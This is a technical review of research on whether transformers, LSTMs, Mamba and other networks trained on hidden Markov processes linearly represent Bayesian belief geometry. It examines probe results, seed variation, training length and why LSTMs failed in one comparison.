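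and the order of the b's and c's makes no difference. The belief vector is proportional to (e^t, −1 − t, −1), so the beliefs lie on a smooth curve. The chance that the next token is a contains the factor e^t − 1 − t, which is zero at t = 0 and positive everywhere else. A second a straight after the first is therefore impossible. After ab the chance of an a is 6%, and after acc it is 31%.

Because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, an irrational number, some string of b's and c's can bring any t back as close to zero as one likes. An a is then almost impossible. Every belief on the curve is therefore on the boundary of what the process permits, so that boundary must follow the curve. The region of possible beliefs has flat sides in a finite hidden Markov model, and polynomial equations describe its boundary in a finite quantum system. The curve here is exponential, so it cannot match either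 kind of boundary.

These impossibility results apply to sequences of unlimited length. Over eight tokens, a hidden Markov model with enough latent states can reproduce any process exactly. For FRDN, it would only have to count b's. The networks therefore did nothing that an ordinary finite machine could not do, and Riechers and colleagues call the representations only "nominally" quantum. The experiment can still test whether the networks learn the compact description with a few real numbers or a bulkier classical one.

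### What the networks held

The true beliefs fitted well in all sixteen networks, and better than in either control (the untrained network and the three-token Markov approximation). This was true of the plain recurrent network on all four processes, although it has no gates to protect its memory.

The paper shows these errors in bar charts without printing the values, so it supports the claim that every architecture passed, but not a ranking of the four. SimplexAI's public collection of the sixteen trained networks, *quantum-representations*, also contains the regression results for anyone who wants to compare the architectures.

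The paper reports that on the Bloch Walk, the transformer's and the LSTM's errors both fell by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 epochs, at most 0.2% of training. The errors kept falling as the prediction loss fell, while the fit to the Markov approximation stayed poor throughout. The paper plots each error as a fraction of that network's error before training, so the curves show that both networks improved at a similar pace, but not whether they ended up equally accurate.

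The other numbers come from comparing the angles between pairs of beliefs. The table shows them next to two properties of the processes that affect how informative a good fit is. The number of different beliefs follows from the update rules.

| Process | Different beliefs in contexts of up to eight tokens | Can an affine map recover the beliefs from next-token probabilities? | Angles, true beliefs (R²) | Angles, Markov approximation (R²) |
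|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | thousands | yes | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | at most 13,121 | yes | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Moon | 80 | yes | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.36 |
| FRDN | 16 | no | not given | not given |

The ranges cover both the transformer and the LSTM. The angles add little evidence beyond a low regression error, and the Markov approximation is a weak baseline.

### How much of the agreement follows from good prediction?

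Four quite different networks trained on the Bloch Walk all represent a continuous disc. As explained earlier, a linear probe can read the next-token log-probabilities from the last layer of any good predictor. For this process, the difference between the log-probabilities of tokens 0 and 1 is 2 artanh(0.275z), which stays within 3% of a straight line in z across the disc. Tokens 2 and 3 give x in the same way. Any network that predicts the Bloch Walk well must therefore pass an almost undistorted copy of the disc to its output layer, so the four networks may share this geometry only because they all predict accurately.

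Mess3 is a somewhat better test because the logarithms distort its triangle more. A clean fractal is therefore mild evidence that the network represents more than its output, but it is hard to judge how strong that evidence is without a control for the output alone.

The FRDN result is good evidence that all four architectures keep count of the b's even when the next prediction doesn't require it, but weak evidence that they arrange the counts in the same way. FRDN should be a decisive test, since its next-token prediction is a single number and its beliefs need three coordinates, but it has too few beliefs. Contexts of up to eight tokens give only sixteen, eight for the possible counts of b's since the last a and eight for contexts that contain only b's. As with RRXOR, the probe could therefore fit almost perfectly even if the network arranged the beliefs arbitrarily. Cross-validation wouldn't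 catch this, because a held-out context nearly always shares its belief with contexts used in the fit.

Moon has the same weakness in a milder form, since its 80 beliefs are still far fewer than the probe's inputs. A very demanding test of the shared geometry would need a process with both thousands of beliefs and next-token degeneracy, and none of the four processes has both.

The networks also had enough training data that they could have learned the right prediction for each context separately. There are only 6,561 strings of eight Mess3 tokens, so the standard 512 million sequences contain each string about 78,000 times on average. For the Bloch Walk, the average is about 7,800. Each context used in the probe is therefore likely to have appeared in training.

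### One seed, one size

All sixteen runs used seed 42, so there is only one network for each combination of architecture and process. That would be a serious problem for a claim that one architecture does better than another, but it matters less for the claim that they all succeed. If networks at these settings failed a fifth of the time, the probability of sixteen successes in a row would be about 3%. But this assumes that nobody chose the runs for their results, and two of the transformers did get special treatment.

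The transformers for FRDN and Moon did not use the standard settings, because Riechers and colleagues found that they "trained better" with others. Both used batches of 16 instead of 128 and 20 batches per epoch instead of 200, so they saw one eightieth as many sequences as the recurrent networks and made one tenth as many weight updates. The FRDN transformer also had no schedule for lowering its learning rate. Tuning a network until it predicts well is reasonable if the question is what good predictors have in common. But on these two processes the networks differ in training as well as architecture, and the paper doesn't report what geometry the transformers learned under the standard settings. It also doesn't list the final losses of the sixteen networks, which readers would need to check that all of them predict about equally well.

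The paper's broadest claim is that the representations are "invariant to the choice of hyperparameters", but all sixteen documented networks have the same depth and width. The twelve recurrent networks come from a single sweep, apparently from November 2024, with run numbers between 48 and 71. The group therefore evidently trained other networks, perhaps of other sizes, but the paper doesn't report their errors. The best published support for the claim is that the 2024 and 2025 transformers both learned the Mess3 fractal with different heads, optimisers and context lengths, though this covers only two settings for one architecture.

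Riechers and colleagues also describe the geometries in transformers and LSTMs as "essentially identical". They compare each network only with the calculated beliefs, so the phrase applies to the decoded figures, not to the activations as a whole.

### The 2026 version

A later version of the work, *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* (2026), appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. Its abstract reports the same main result for the same four architectures, that a single affine map decodes the predicted beliefs from each network's activations. It shifts the emphasis from universality to what determines how a network arranges its features, the separate pieces of information it represents. It proposes that the data determine which features a predictor needs, while the class of the generator (classical, quantum or more general) determines the geometry of its beliefs.

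The 2025 paper says that the geometry depends only on the process and not on the model that generated it. This is consistent with the claim above if "class" means the most restrictive class with a finite generator for the process, because that class is a property of the data. For example, if an experimenter generated Mess3 with a quantum device, the networks would still learn the triangle.

The new abstract doesn't repeat the claim about hyperparameters. It describes one process from each class. The quantum process, whose beliefs are Bloch vectors, appears to be the Bloch Walk. If so, the main result no longer includes FRDN, the only one of the original four processes with next-token degeneracy.

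## Do state-space models hold it too, and why did LSTMs fail in one comparison?

Riechers and colleagues compared sixteen networks, none of which was a state-space model. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested Mamba against a transformer, an LSTM and a feedforward network, and Mamba had the smallest error. The LSTM failed, with an error about as large as the feedforward network's, even though LSTMs had passed the affine probe on every fixed process in the earlier comparison.

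### A new process in every sequence

A network trained on a single process can store that process's probabilities in its weights. Agarwal and colleagues rule this out by drawing a new hidden Markov model for every sequence, with five latent states and five symbols. The matrix T gives the probabilities of moving between latent states, and the matrix E gives the probability that each latent state emits each symbol. Each row of both matrices is drawn uniformly at random from all possible probability distributions. The sequence starts with a header that describes the two matrices. Twenty symbols follow, and the network makes a prediction after each one.

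The header has only ten tokens, but the matrices together have fifty entries in ten rows. Each token therefore probably stands for one row, though the paper doesn't explain the encoding.

An ideal predictor looks up the right numbers in the header and uses them to update its belief α:

α_t(s) ∝ E(o_t | s) × Σ_s′ T(s | s′) α_{t−1}(s′)

The sum moves the old belief one step through T, and the factor E(o_t | s) gives more weight to latent states that are likely to emit the observed symbol o_t. This is the Bayesian update described earlier, including the division by the total, but its coefficients change with every sequence.

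Mamba and the LSTM both had nine layers of width 256. The feedforward network had 18 to 20 layers and received all the previous tokens as one long input. Training took 100,000 steps of 64 sequences, with each of the 6.4 million sequences drawn from a different hidden Markov model. Every architecture used the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule.

Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the absolute difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the ideal predictor's, averaged over positions. The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p log₂ p, measures its uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for certainty and 2.32 for five equally likely outcomes. The researchers also ran two other tasks that help explain why the LSTM failed.

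| Network | Parameters | Hidden Markov task, error in bits | Bijection task, error in bits | Recall task, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 3.77 million | 0.024 ± 0.009 | 0.010 ± 0.001 | 97.8% |
| Transformer | 2.7 million | 0.049 | 0.007 | 100% |
| LSTM | 4.77 million | 0.411 ± 0.003 | 0.009 ± 0.000 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 2.7 million | 0.40 | 1.85 | not given |

The ± figures are standard deviations over five seeds, and the parameter counts are for the hidden Markov task. In the bijection task, each sequence reveals a new one-to-one mapping between twenty inputs and twenty outputs, one pair at a time. In the recall task, the network receives a list of cues, each with a target, and must then output the target for one of those cues.

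### How bad is 0.41 bits?

Agarwal and colleagues describe the training target once as the next symbol and once as the current latent state. The size of the errors suggests it was the latent state. A prediction of the next symbol averages over several latent states, which makes it nearly uniform. By a rough calculation, its entropy in random models of this kind is only about 0.12 bits below the maximum. A network that always gave all five symbols the same probability would therefore have an error of about 0.12 bits, far less than the LSTM's 0.41.

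Beliefs about the latent state are less uniform, with an average entropy of about 1.8 bits, so always giving the five latent states equal probability would produce an error of about 0.5 bits. A network can't do better than this without the header, because the numbering of the latent states is arbitrary. The LSTM's error was only slightly lower.

By a similar estimate, a predictor that used the header correctly but forgot every symbol except the latest would have an error of about 0.2 bits, half the LSTM's. Failing to carry beliefs from one step to the next therefore can't fully explain the LSTM's error, and the LSTM evidently also failed to use the header properly.

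Matching entropies doesn't guarantee matching predictions, since (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) have the same entropy. Agarwal and colleagues checked full distributions for a transformer but reported only entropy errors for Mamba and the LSTM.

### Five clusters are not a simplex

The geometric evidence for Mamba is a plot of its last layer's activations, which form five clusters. Each cluster contains contexts that share the same most likely latent state, though the uncertainty about that state varies within the cluster. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the clusters as the corners of the belief simplex, the five-state counterpart of the Mess3 triangle.

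Most of the beliefs in this task are far from any corner of the simplex. A belief of (0.48, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04), for example, has an entropy of about 1.9 bits, which is close to the average. Beliefs from many random models spread continuously over the whole simplex, so an affine copy of them would be one continuous cloud. Separate clusters are therefore, if anything, evidence against an affine copy, at least in the plotted directions.

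The training target offers a simpler explanation, which is that the activations may cluster by the output the network is about to produce. A network trained to output the probability of each latent state must make the most likely state easy to read from its last layer. The clusters also pool sequences from thousands of different models, and the "third latent state" of one model shares only its number with the third latent state of another.

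Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a linear regression from each layer to the entropy of the ideal belief. For Mamba, R² rose from 0.025 in the first layer to 0.40 in the last. In the LSTM's last layer, R² was 0.004, and a single direction accounted for 92.3% of the variance, compared with 21.9% in Mamba. They conclude that the LSTM's representation had collapsed to a line unrelated to the belief.

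Entropy is a poor target for testing whether a network represents the beliefs. Even if a network's activations were exactly the five belief probabilities, a linear regression from them to entropy would have an R² of 0, lower than the LSTM's 0.004. This is because, averaged over random models, no latent state is special, so entropy has the same covariance with each probability. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the five covariances add up to zero, and each must be zero. Mamba's 0.40 shows that its last layer contains more than a linear copy of the beliefs, but not whether it contains the beliefs themselves.

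The LSTM's poor output is the best evidence that it lacked accurate beliefs. Its near-collapse to one dimension is consistent with this, although a probe can recover beliefs even from directions with very little variance.

A proper test would fit an affine map from the activations to all five belief probabilities. It should probably start with one header at a time, because a map that works for one process may not work for another. In the language model Qwen3.5-9B, Balcells and colleagues found that a probe fitted to one version of a process decoded beliefs well for similar versions but poorly for dissimilar ones. If a single map worked for every header in Mamba, that would be much stronger evidence than the clusters.

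### Do LSTM gates ignore content?

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to its architecture. They distinguish "accumulation", collecting evidence about something that stays fixed, from "transport", carrying a belief forward while the latent state changes. They argue that Mamba can do both but the LSTM can only accumulate, because LSTMs use "fixed gating", with gates that do not depend on how the contents of different positions relate to each other.

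The equation for an LSTM's forget gate is

f_t = σ(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

where x_t is the current input, h_{t−1} is the previous hidden state, and σ squashes each number to between 0 and 1. The other two gates have the same form with different weights. The weights are fixed after training, but the gates change with every token. They also depend on earlier tokens, because the hidden state does. Agarwal and colleagues themselves note elsewhere in the paper that the gates depend on h_{t−1} and x_t.

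Mamba's coefficients have a narrower dependence. Within a layer, they are functions of the current input only, not of the recurrent state. *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the architecture, even describes the gates of recurrent networks as an instance of its own selection mechanism. It proves that, in a simple special case, Mamba's update reduces to

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t, with g_t = σ(Linear(x_t))

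which is an ordinary gated recurrence. Content-dependent gating therefore can't be what Mamba has and the LSTM lacks.

With Mamba's usual settings, each of its layers in this experiment would also carry more numbers from step to step than each LSTM layer (8,192 compared with 512). Mamba has residual connections and normalisation around every layer, which make deep networks easier to train, but Agarwal and colleagues mention neither for their nine-layer LSTM.

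### Can LSTMs track a changing latent state?

LSTMs succeeded on Mess3, whose latent state changes at a tenth of all steps, so they can carry beliefs through changing latent states. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) also tested this ability, by training networks on flips of a coin whose bias changes to a new random value at unannounced moments. The ideal predictor has to weigh every possible history of changes. An LSTM with a single recurrent layer came close to this predictor's performance and was among the best networks at handling sequences longer than those in training.

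Theory also gives no sign of a fundamental barrier. Bishop and Bonilla (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Universal Approximation of Bayesian Filters*, derive error bounds for recurrent networks that approximate Bayesian belief updates.

The training target is also unlikely to explain the LSTM's failure. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, trained recurrent networks and transformers to output the true belief after each symbol. They trained each network on five million sequences of 120 symbols, all from one fixed hidden Markov model. A one-layer recurrent network without gates learned every task they tried, faster than the transformers and at least as accurately. The transformers learned every hidden Markov model when trained on true beliefs, but failed on some hard ones when trained to predict the next symbol. Training the LSTM to predict latent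 states should therefore have made learning easier, if anything.

### Fixed rules and changing rules

LSTMs succeed in these experiments when the rule for updating the belief is the same in every sequence. In Mess3, updating on the token a always means multiplying by the same matrix, which training can build into the weights. The update rule for the coin flips is also fixed, even though the biases are new each time, because the pattern of changes has the same probabilities throughout training.

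In the header task, the rule itself is new. Each update takes 25 products of an entry of T and an entry of the old belief, then five more products with entries of E. The network must store the header, find the entries for the current symbol, and multiply them by a belief it is also storing. The task therefore tests lookup as well as latent-state tracking.

The other two tasks support this explanation. The LSTM did well on bijections, where inputs never repeat, so it only needed to remember which outputs had already appeared. It scored 0.5% on recall, where guessing among 256 possible targets would give 0.4%. Recall only requires storing a list and finding an item in it, with no changing latent state to track.

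Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, tested changing rules without a header. Each sequence contains example strings from a new random automaton, equivalent to a hidden Markov model, and the network has to infer the automaton from the examples. Transformers clearly outperformed LSTMs and other recurrent networks. LSTMs therefore also struggle when they have to work out a new rule from examples, not only when they have to read a header.

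Using what a header contains can be much harder than reading it, even for a transformer. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, gave transformers sequences in which the symbols' meanings change each time and a header shows their order. A transformer trained only to decode the header reached 100% accuracy. One that also had to do modular arithmetic with the result reached 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The task is different and no LSTM was tested, so this only shows that such a bottleneck can exist.

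### Or did the LSTM just train badly?

The task is hard because its rules change, but an LSTM might still be able to learn it with better training. Agarwal and colleagues write that their results describe what each architecture achieved under standard training, and that the gaps might narrow with special initialisation or a broader search over settings.

That possibility is worth taking seriously because Agarwal and colleagues stacked nine LSTM layers, which is unusual. Genewein and colleagues used a single recurrent layer, as did Hu and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues also chose the settings for each architecture in preliminary experiments, while Agarwal and colleagues report one LSTM configuration, with the same learning rate as the other architectures.

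Training length could also matter. One transformer that Dalal and colleagues trained made no progress for 80,000 steps, then suddenly learned its task. The LSTM runs ended after 100,000 steps, so they might have stopped on a similar plateau. The small spread of 0.003 bits over five seeds rules out one unlucky start, but five runs with the same unsuitable settings would also agree. The feedforward network's error was almost identical, which suggests that both architectures got stuck at a similar crude strategy.

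The transformer results show how much settings can matter. Agarwal and colleagues trained a second transformer, not shown in the table, on the same task and report an error of 0.000075 bits. They put both transformers at about 2.7 million parameters, though the stated depth and width of the second imply about 7 million. The error is also hard to reconcile with the divergence they report between predicted and ideal distributions for this task, 0.00011 nats, which would normally come with entropy errors of around 0.005 bits. But even an error of 0.005 bits would be about a tenth of the first transformer's. That tenfold difference is larger than the gap between the LSTM and the transformer in the table, and it would put the transformer ahead of Mamba.

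The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of changing rules, which the LSTM had to look up, and training that didn't suit it. Two experiments would help separate these causes. Training the same nine-layer LSTM on one fixed hidden Markov model would show whether it can track beliefs with these settings. Training a one- or two-layer LSTM on the header task for longer would show whether the changing rules remain an obstacle.

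### What could a state-space model hold?

Shai and colleagues predicted that Mamba would share the geometry, but this appears to be untested. I found no published experiment that fitted an affine probe from Mamba, or any other selective state-space model, to the beliefs of Mess3 or a similar fixed process. Probes of Mamba on deterministic tasks such as parity can't test the prediction, because the state is always certain there, so every belief is at a corner of the simplex.

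*On the Relation of State Space Models and Hidden Markov Models* (2026) points out that the state of a model such as Mamba is an ordinary vector with no built-in probabilistic meaning. Any beliefs in it therefore have to come from training. The model's linear update also makes some ways of storing those beliefs harder than others.

The only nonlinear step in the Bayesian update is dividing by the total, which a network could do at the end. A linear recurrence with a full matrix for each token could therefore carry an unnormalised belief exactly. But Mamba multiplies each number in its state separately, and these multiplications give the same product in any order. Order does matter for the Mess3 matrices, since the token sequences ab and ba lead to different beliefs. Mamba can still track token order through the inputs it adds at each step and through its other layers, but a single layer can't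 copy the Bayesian update directly.

A linear recurrence could store logarithms of beliefs instead. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can be exact when each latent state has only one possible successor. If the latent state departs from this pattern with a small probability of order ε, their linear filter's error rate in identifying the latent state is of order ε log(1/ε), the best rate any nonlinear method can achieve.

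A simple recurrence for Mess3 keeps one number for each of the three latent states, starting from zero. At each step, it multiplies all three by 0.789, then adds 2.43, the logarithm of 0.85/0.075, to the number for the latent state that matches the new token. Exponentiating the three numbers and dividing each result by their sum gives the probabilities. The factor 0.789 makes these exact for all contexts of one or two tokens. After abc, the recurrence gives (0.200, 0.300, 0.500), while the true belief is (0.178, 0.280, 0.542), so even this crude method predicts Mess3 quite well.

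However, its state is not an affine copy of the beliefs. As the context grows from nothing to a, aa and aaa, the first number rises by 2.43, 1.92 and 1.51, while the corresponding probability rises by 0.52, 0.12 and 0.02. No affine map takes the first series to the second, so a probe of this state would recover a distorted triangle, even though the state contains everything needed to compute the probabilities.

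Mamba has nonlinear steps between its recurrences, which could turn such logarithms into beliefs. Orvieto, De and colleagues prove in *On the Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Nonlinear Projections* that linear recurrences alternating with small feedforward networks can approximate any sufficiently regular map between sequences. In their construction, the recurrence only stores the input, and the feedforward network performs the nonlinear computation. The belief geometry might therefore appear in Mamba's residual stream but not in its recurrent state, so a probe should test both.

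Other theoretical results describe what state-space models can compute, but not the geometry that training produces. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) proves that a simplified selective layer can reproduce the Kalman filter, the ideal estimator for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Once the filter's gains are known, its estimate updates linearly, so it suits the architecture better than beliefs about Mess3 do. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) proves that Mamba can represent the best predictor for a Markov chain with unknown probabilities when the next symbol depends only on the current one. If the next symbol depends on the last k symbols, the required state size grows exponentially with k.

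The closest experimental evidence comes from simpler networks. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports near-optimal prediction by recurrent networks that are linear except for the final conversion to probabilities. The trained networks also contained low-dimensional representations of the latent-state probabilities, although their training data did not include the latent states. This makes it more plausible that Mamba would learn something similar, but these networks lack Mamba's input-dependent coefficients and nonlinear layers.

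## Do different random seeds and longer training lead to the same geometry?

Riechers and colleagues used a single seed for all sixteen of their networks, so their experiment can't show how much two runs of the same architecture differ. Two runs can agree at three levels. The weakest is that both reach a low probe error. The next is that their remaining errors also match, meaning that both networks misplace the same contexts in the same direction. The strongest is that an affine map turns one network's activations into the other's, including everything they contain besides beliefs.

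A perfect, invertible map between the activations would guarantee the other two kinds of agreement, because any probe of one network would have an exact counterpart in the other, but those two don't guarantee such a map. Most of the published evidence concerns low probe error, the weakest of the three.

### Sixteen transformers

Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as many as Shai and colleagues used. Each transformer has four blocks and about 142,000 parameters. Each block has one attention head of width 8 and a feedforward layer of width 256. Every step used 64 newly sampled sequences of ten tokens, so each run used 640 million sequences. Only 59,049 different ten-token sequences exist, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain any remaining error.

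Farrugia-Roberts tracked two quantities throughout training. The excess loss is the network's prediction loss on 1,024 held-out sequences minus the loss of the exact Bayesian predictor on the same sequences. The probe error is the mean squared error of the beliefs that a linear probe decodes from the last layer. Both kept falling roughly as power laws, so for each quantity, every tenfold increase in training divided it by about the same factor. He claims only this rough shape, because each curve seems to have several stretches with different exponents.

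His plots show the average and a curve for every seed. The paper gives no standard deviation or range, though, and describes the trend of the group rather than of each run. The pictures of the sharpening fractal come from one seed.

Late in training, the measured excess loss is too noisy to compare seeds reliably. It sometimes drops below zero, because a network can by chance predict a finite set of sequences better than the ideal predictor does. For a nearly optimal network, the variance of this noise on each prediction is about twice the true excess loss. Averaged over about 10,000 predictions, the noise is as large as the excess loss when that loss is around 0.0002 nats per token. The probe error avoids this problem because it compares the network with exact beliefs instead of randomly sampled tokens.

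Farrugia-Roberts also stresses that he found only a correlation between better representations and better predictions. In Mess3, some correlation is hard to avoid because the next-token probabilities are a scaled-down copy of the beliefs.

### A hundred million steps

Farrugia-Roberts let one more transformer train for 100 million steps. Its probe error fell roughly as before for about 30 million steps, then rose, and seemed to be levelling off towards the end.

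One would not expect this from a network approaching the exact beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching something else nearby. He cites *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that a transformer of finite size can't express the Bayesian beliefs exactly.

His model treats the network's activations on a large, fixed batch of sequences as one point in a space with very many dimensions. After n training steps, the network is at γ(n). It converges to a limit α, while the exact beliefs correspond to a different point, β = α + δ, with δ small. Suppose the squared distance to the limit shrinks as a power law:

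‖γ(n) − α‖² = A n^(−E)

The squared error relative to the exact beliefs is then

‖β − γ(n)‖² = A n^(−E) − 2(γ(n) − α)·δ + ‖δ‖²

Early in training, the first term is much larger than the others, so the error looks like a power law. At the end, only ‖δ‖² remains. In between, the middle term also matters, and it depends on the direction from which the network approaches its limit α. If β lies close to the path, the network passes close to β on the way to α.

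For example, suppose δ has length 1, A = 100 and E = 1. The table compares two paths. The first passes close to β, and the cosine of the angle between γ(n) − α and δ is 0.8. The second approaches α at right angles to δ.

| Steps n | Squared distance to the limit α | Squared error, path close to β | Squared error, path at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 101 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.9 | 11 |
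| 100 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| in the limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first path, the squared error falls to a minimum of 0.36 and then rises back towards 1, even though the network gets closer to its own limit with every step. On the second path, the error levels off without a dip.

Farrugia-Roberts devised the model after he saw the error rise, so the rise can't count as evidence for it. The plateau is better evidence, because he predicted it before it appeared. But the model doesn't match the observed curve quantitatively when he holds the angle constant and fits the other parameters, so he thinks the activations may not approach α as a strict power law.

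The probe is affine, so the error would still be zero if the limit were only a distorted triangle with straight sides. The error can plateau above zero only if δ is something no affine map can remove, such as a bend in the triangle's sides or a few contexts in slightly wrong places.

### Other reasons for a plateau

One such bend could come from the network's output. If long training left little in the last layer except the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, a probe would recover the slightly swollen triangle described earlier. For Mess3 contexts of three tokens, the best affine map from the exact log-probabilities to the beliefs has a mean squared error of about 0.0035, summed over the three coordinates. This minimum error depends only on the process, so it would be the same for every architecture. Farrugia-Roberts plots the plateau but doesn't give its height in the text. Anyone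 with the trained network could check whether its error approaches this value.

Training noise may also contribute to the plateau. The paper gives a learning rate of 0.01 and mentions no schedule for lowering it. With batches of only 64 sequences, random variation between batches would keep the weights moving slightly, which alone could stop the error from falling further. Noise doesn't obviously explain why the error rose first. Lowering the learning rate at the end of the run would show how much of the plateau is due to noise.

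And this was a single run. A different seed might turn around later, or not at all.

### A shared figure with different limits

Piotrowski and colleagues call the belief geometry "architecture-independent", which is correct for the exact beliefs β because they depend only on the process. But if Farrugia-Roberts is right, networks converge to a nearby limit α, which depends on what they can express. A transformer and an LSTM of a given size can express different things, so both could show a crisp Mess3 fractal while converging to slightly different versions of it.

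Probe error can't show whether two networks converge to the same geometry. Suppose two networks have limits at distance 1 from β, so each has a squared probe error of 1. Their limits coincide if the two errors point in the same direction, are about 1.4 apart if the errors are at right angles, and are 2 apart if the errors point in opposite directions.

A direct test would be to subtract the true belief from the decoded one for each context, then correlate these residuals between networks trained for equally long. Strong correlations between seeds of one architecture, but weak ones between architectures, would be evidence for a limit that depends on the architecture. If the residuals were similar across all the networks, a common cause such as the bend from the log-probabilities would be more likely, and it would make sense to remove its contribution before comparing again.

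Averaging the decoded beliefs over seeds is a simple version of the same test. If 16 networks each have a mean squared error of 0.0004, the average of their decoded beliefs has an error of 0.000025 if their errors are unrelated and 0.0004 if their errors are identical.

The experiment is feasible. Farrugia-Roberts needed about 3.7 hours of computing per 10 million steps, so training 16 transformers for 100 million steps each would take roughly 590 hours on the same hardware. Equal training time may still be unfair to some architectures. Hu and colleagues found that recurrent networks were less sensitive than transformers to training settings, so it would be wise to also compare networks at equal loss.

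### Other experiments with several seeds

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on pairs of small processes that influence each other. In their main example, one process is a variant of Mess3 and the other has two latent states, and the token each emits determines which set of probabilities the other uses next. They trained networks from five random seeds per set-up, for 50,000 steps with 25,000 sequences per step. A linear probe of the last layer recovered the beliefs about both processes with an R² of at least 0.992. Over training, the unexplained share of variance fell by a factor of 40 to 280. Untrained networks scored surprisingly high here too, with an R² of at least 0.83 in a version with the two processes' roles swapped.

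Seeds made a difference on a harder process, in which several Mess3-like agents form a ring and each passes its output to the next. With four agents, there are 6,561 possible tokens. Ehrlich and colleagues found that three of the five transformers reached the best possible loss, to within measurement precision, but the other two settled 0.003 to 0.005 nats above it. Transformers that differ only in their seed can therefore differ in how well they learn a process.

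For recurrent networks, the closest evidence comes from neuroscience. Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, trained 20 seeds of each architecture to predict a stream of zeros and ones whose underlying probability jumps at random moments. GRUs with 11 units averaged 99% of optimal performance, with a confidence interval of ±0.1%. Plain recurrent networks of the same size were six times further from the optimum. Foucault and Meyniel also used a linear regression to estimate the precision of the ideal observer's belief from the GRUs. The median correlation with the correct value was 0.82, so the readout captured about two thirds of the variance. The experiment didn't test whether the networks contained other properties of the belief besides its precision.

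Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, measured how well the full belief state could be linearly decoded from GRUs with 50 units. The networks learned to predict future reward instead of the next token, in two tasks modelled on mouse experiments in which a smell signals a drink. Across 12 seeds per task, the average R² was 0.61 in one task and 0.67 in the other, up from 0.38 and 0.41 before training. The standard deviations between seeds, calculated from the reported standard errors, were only about 0.03 and 0.07. Networks trained from different seeds therefore contained similar amounts of linearly decodable information about the beliefs, although in all of them this fell well short of the full belief state.

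Hennig and colleagues also found differences between seeds. In one task, the drink always came during training, so the networks had no examples of a missing drink. When the researchers withheld it, the time the networks' activity took to return to its resting state varied widely, and two of the 12 networks had a second resting state. In the other task, 10% of the drinks were missing during training, and the return times were more similar. The seeds agreed best where the training data determined the right answer. By the same logic, two Mess3 networks might agree on contexts of up to nine tokens and diverge on longer ones.

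In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) studied plain recurrent networks that turn random noise into sequences resembling the output of a hidden Markov model. The networks developed similar looping dynamics for several kinds of process. But they receive no tokens from which to infer a latent state, so the result isn't direct evidence about belief geometry.

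Agarwal and colleagues report small differences between five seeds for Mamba, the LSTM and the transformer, but these are differences in output accuracy, not in internal geometry.

### From one seed to another

None of these experiments fits a map from one seed's activations to another's. Theory gives a reason to expect at least some differences between seeds. If a network's output is a matrix W applied to its last layer h, multiplying h by any invertible matrix M and changing W to undo M leaves every prediction the same, so the data can't determine the distances between activations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simple linear network the training procedure determines M, and therefore whether distances agree between runs. Several of the paper's predictions failed in trained networks that don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

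An affine map can undo a difference of this kind, but not extra content that differs between seeds. Ehrlich and colleagues provide a rough check for such content by counting the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) needed to account for 95% of the variance in the last layer. For the rings of two to five agents, this number differed by at most one between seeds, even though two of the four-agent networks had a higher loss. In all 13 three-agent networks, five components were enough to account for 80% of the variance, whether the residual stream was 60, 120 or 240 dimensions wide.

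Two networks must use the same number of dimensions to match perfectly, but that isn't enough. Networks A and B from the earlier example both use three dimensions but share only two of them.

In another experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues, the number of dimensions varied much more. They drew five random processes from one family and trained a transformer on each. In every case, eight components were needed to explain 95% of the variance in the exact beliefs, but between 10 and 21 were needed for the networks' activations. All five networks predicted about as well as possible, so poor learning can't explain the extra components. However, each network had a different process as well as a different seed, so finding out which caused the variation would require training with several seeds on the same process.

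## Is the belief geometry held in one layer or spread across layers?

Riechers and colleagues joined the activations of all four layers into one vector before fitting their probe, while Farrugia-Roberts and Ehrlich and colleagues probed only the last layer. The choice makes little difference for Mess3, but it can determine whether a probe finds the belief geometry at all for a process in which different beliefs give the same next-token probabilities.

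### Why a transformer's last layer can forget

In a transformer, the attention in each layer uses the residual stream as it enters that layer. In a four-layer network, later tokens can therefore use what an earlier position held after layers 1, 2 and 3, but not after layer 4. The output of layer 4 goes only to the matrix that turns it into next-token probabilities. If a distinction between two beliefs doesn't affect those probabilities, layer 4 can overwrite it without making the network's predictions worse.

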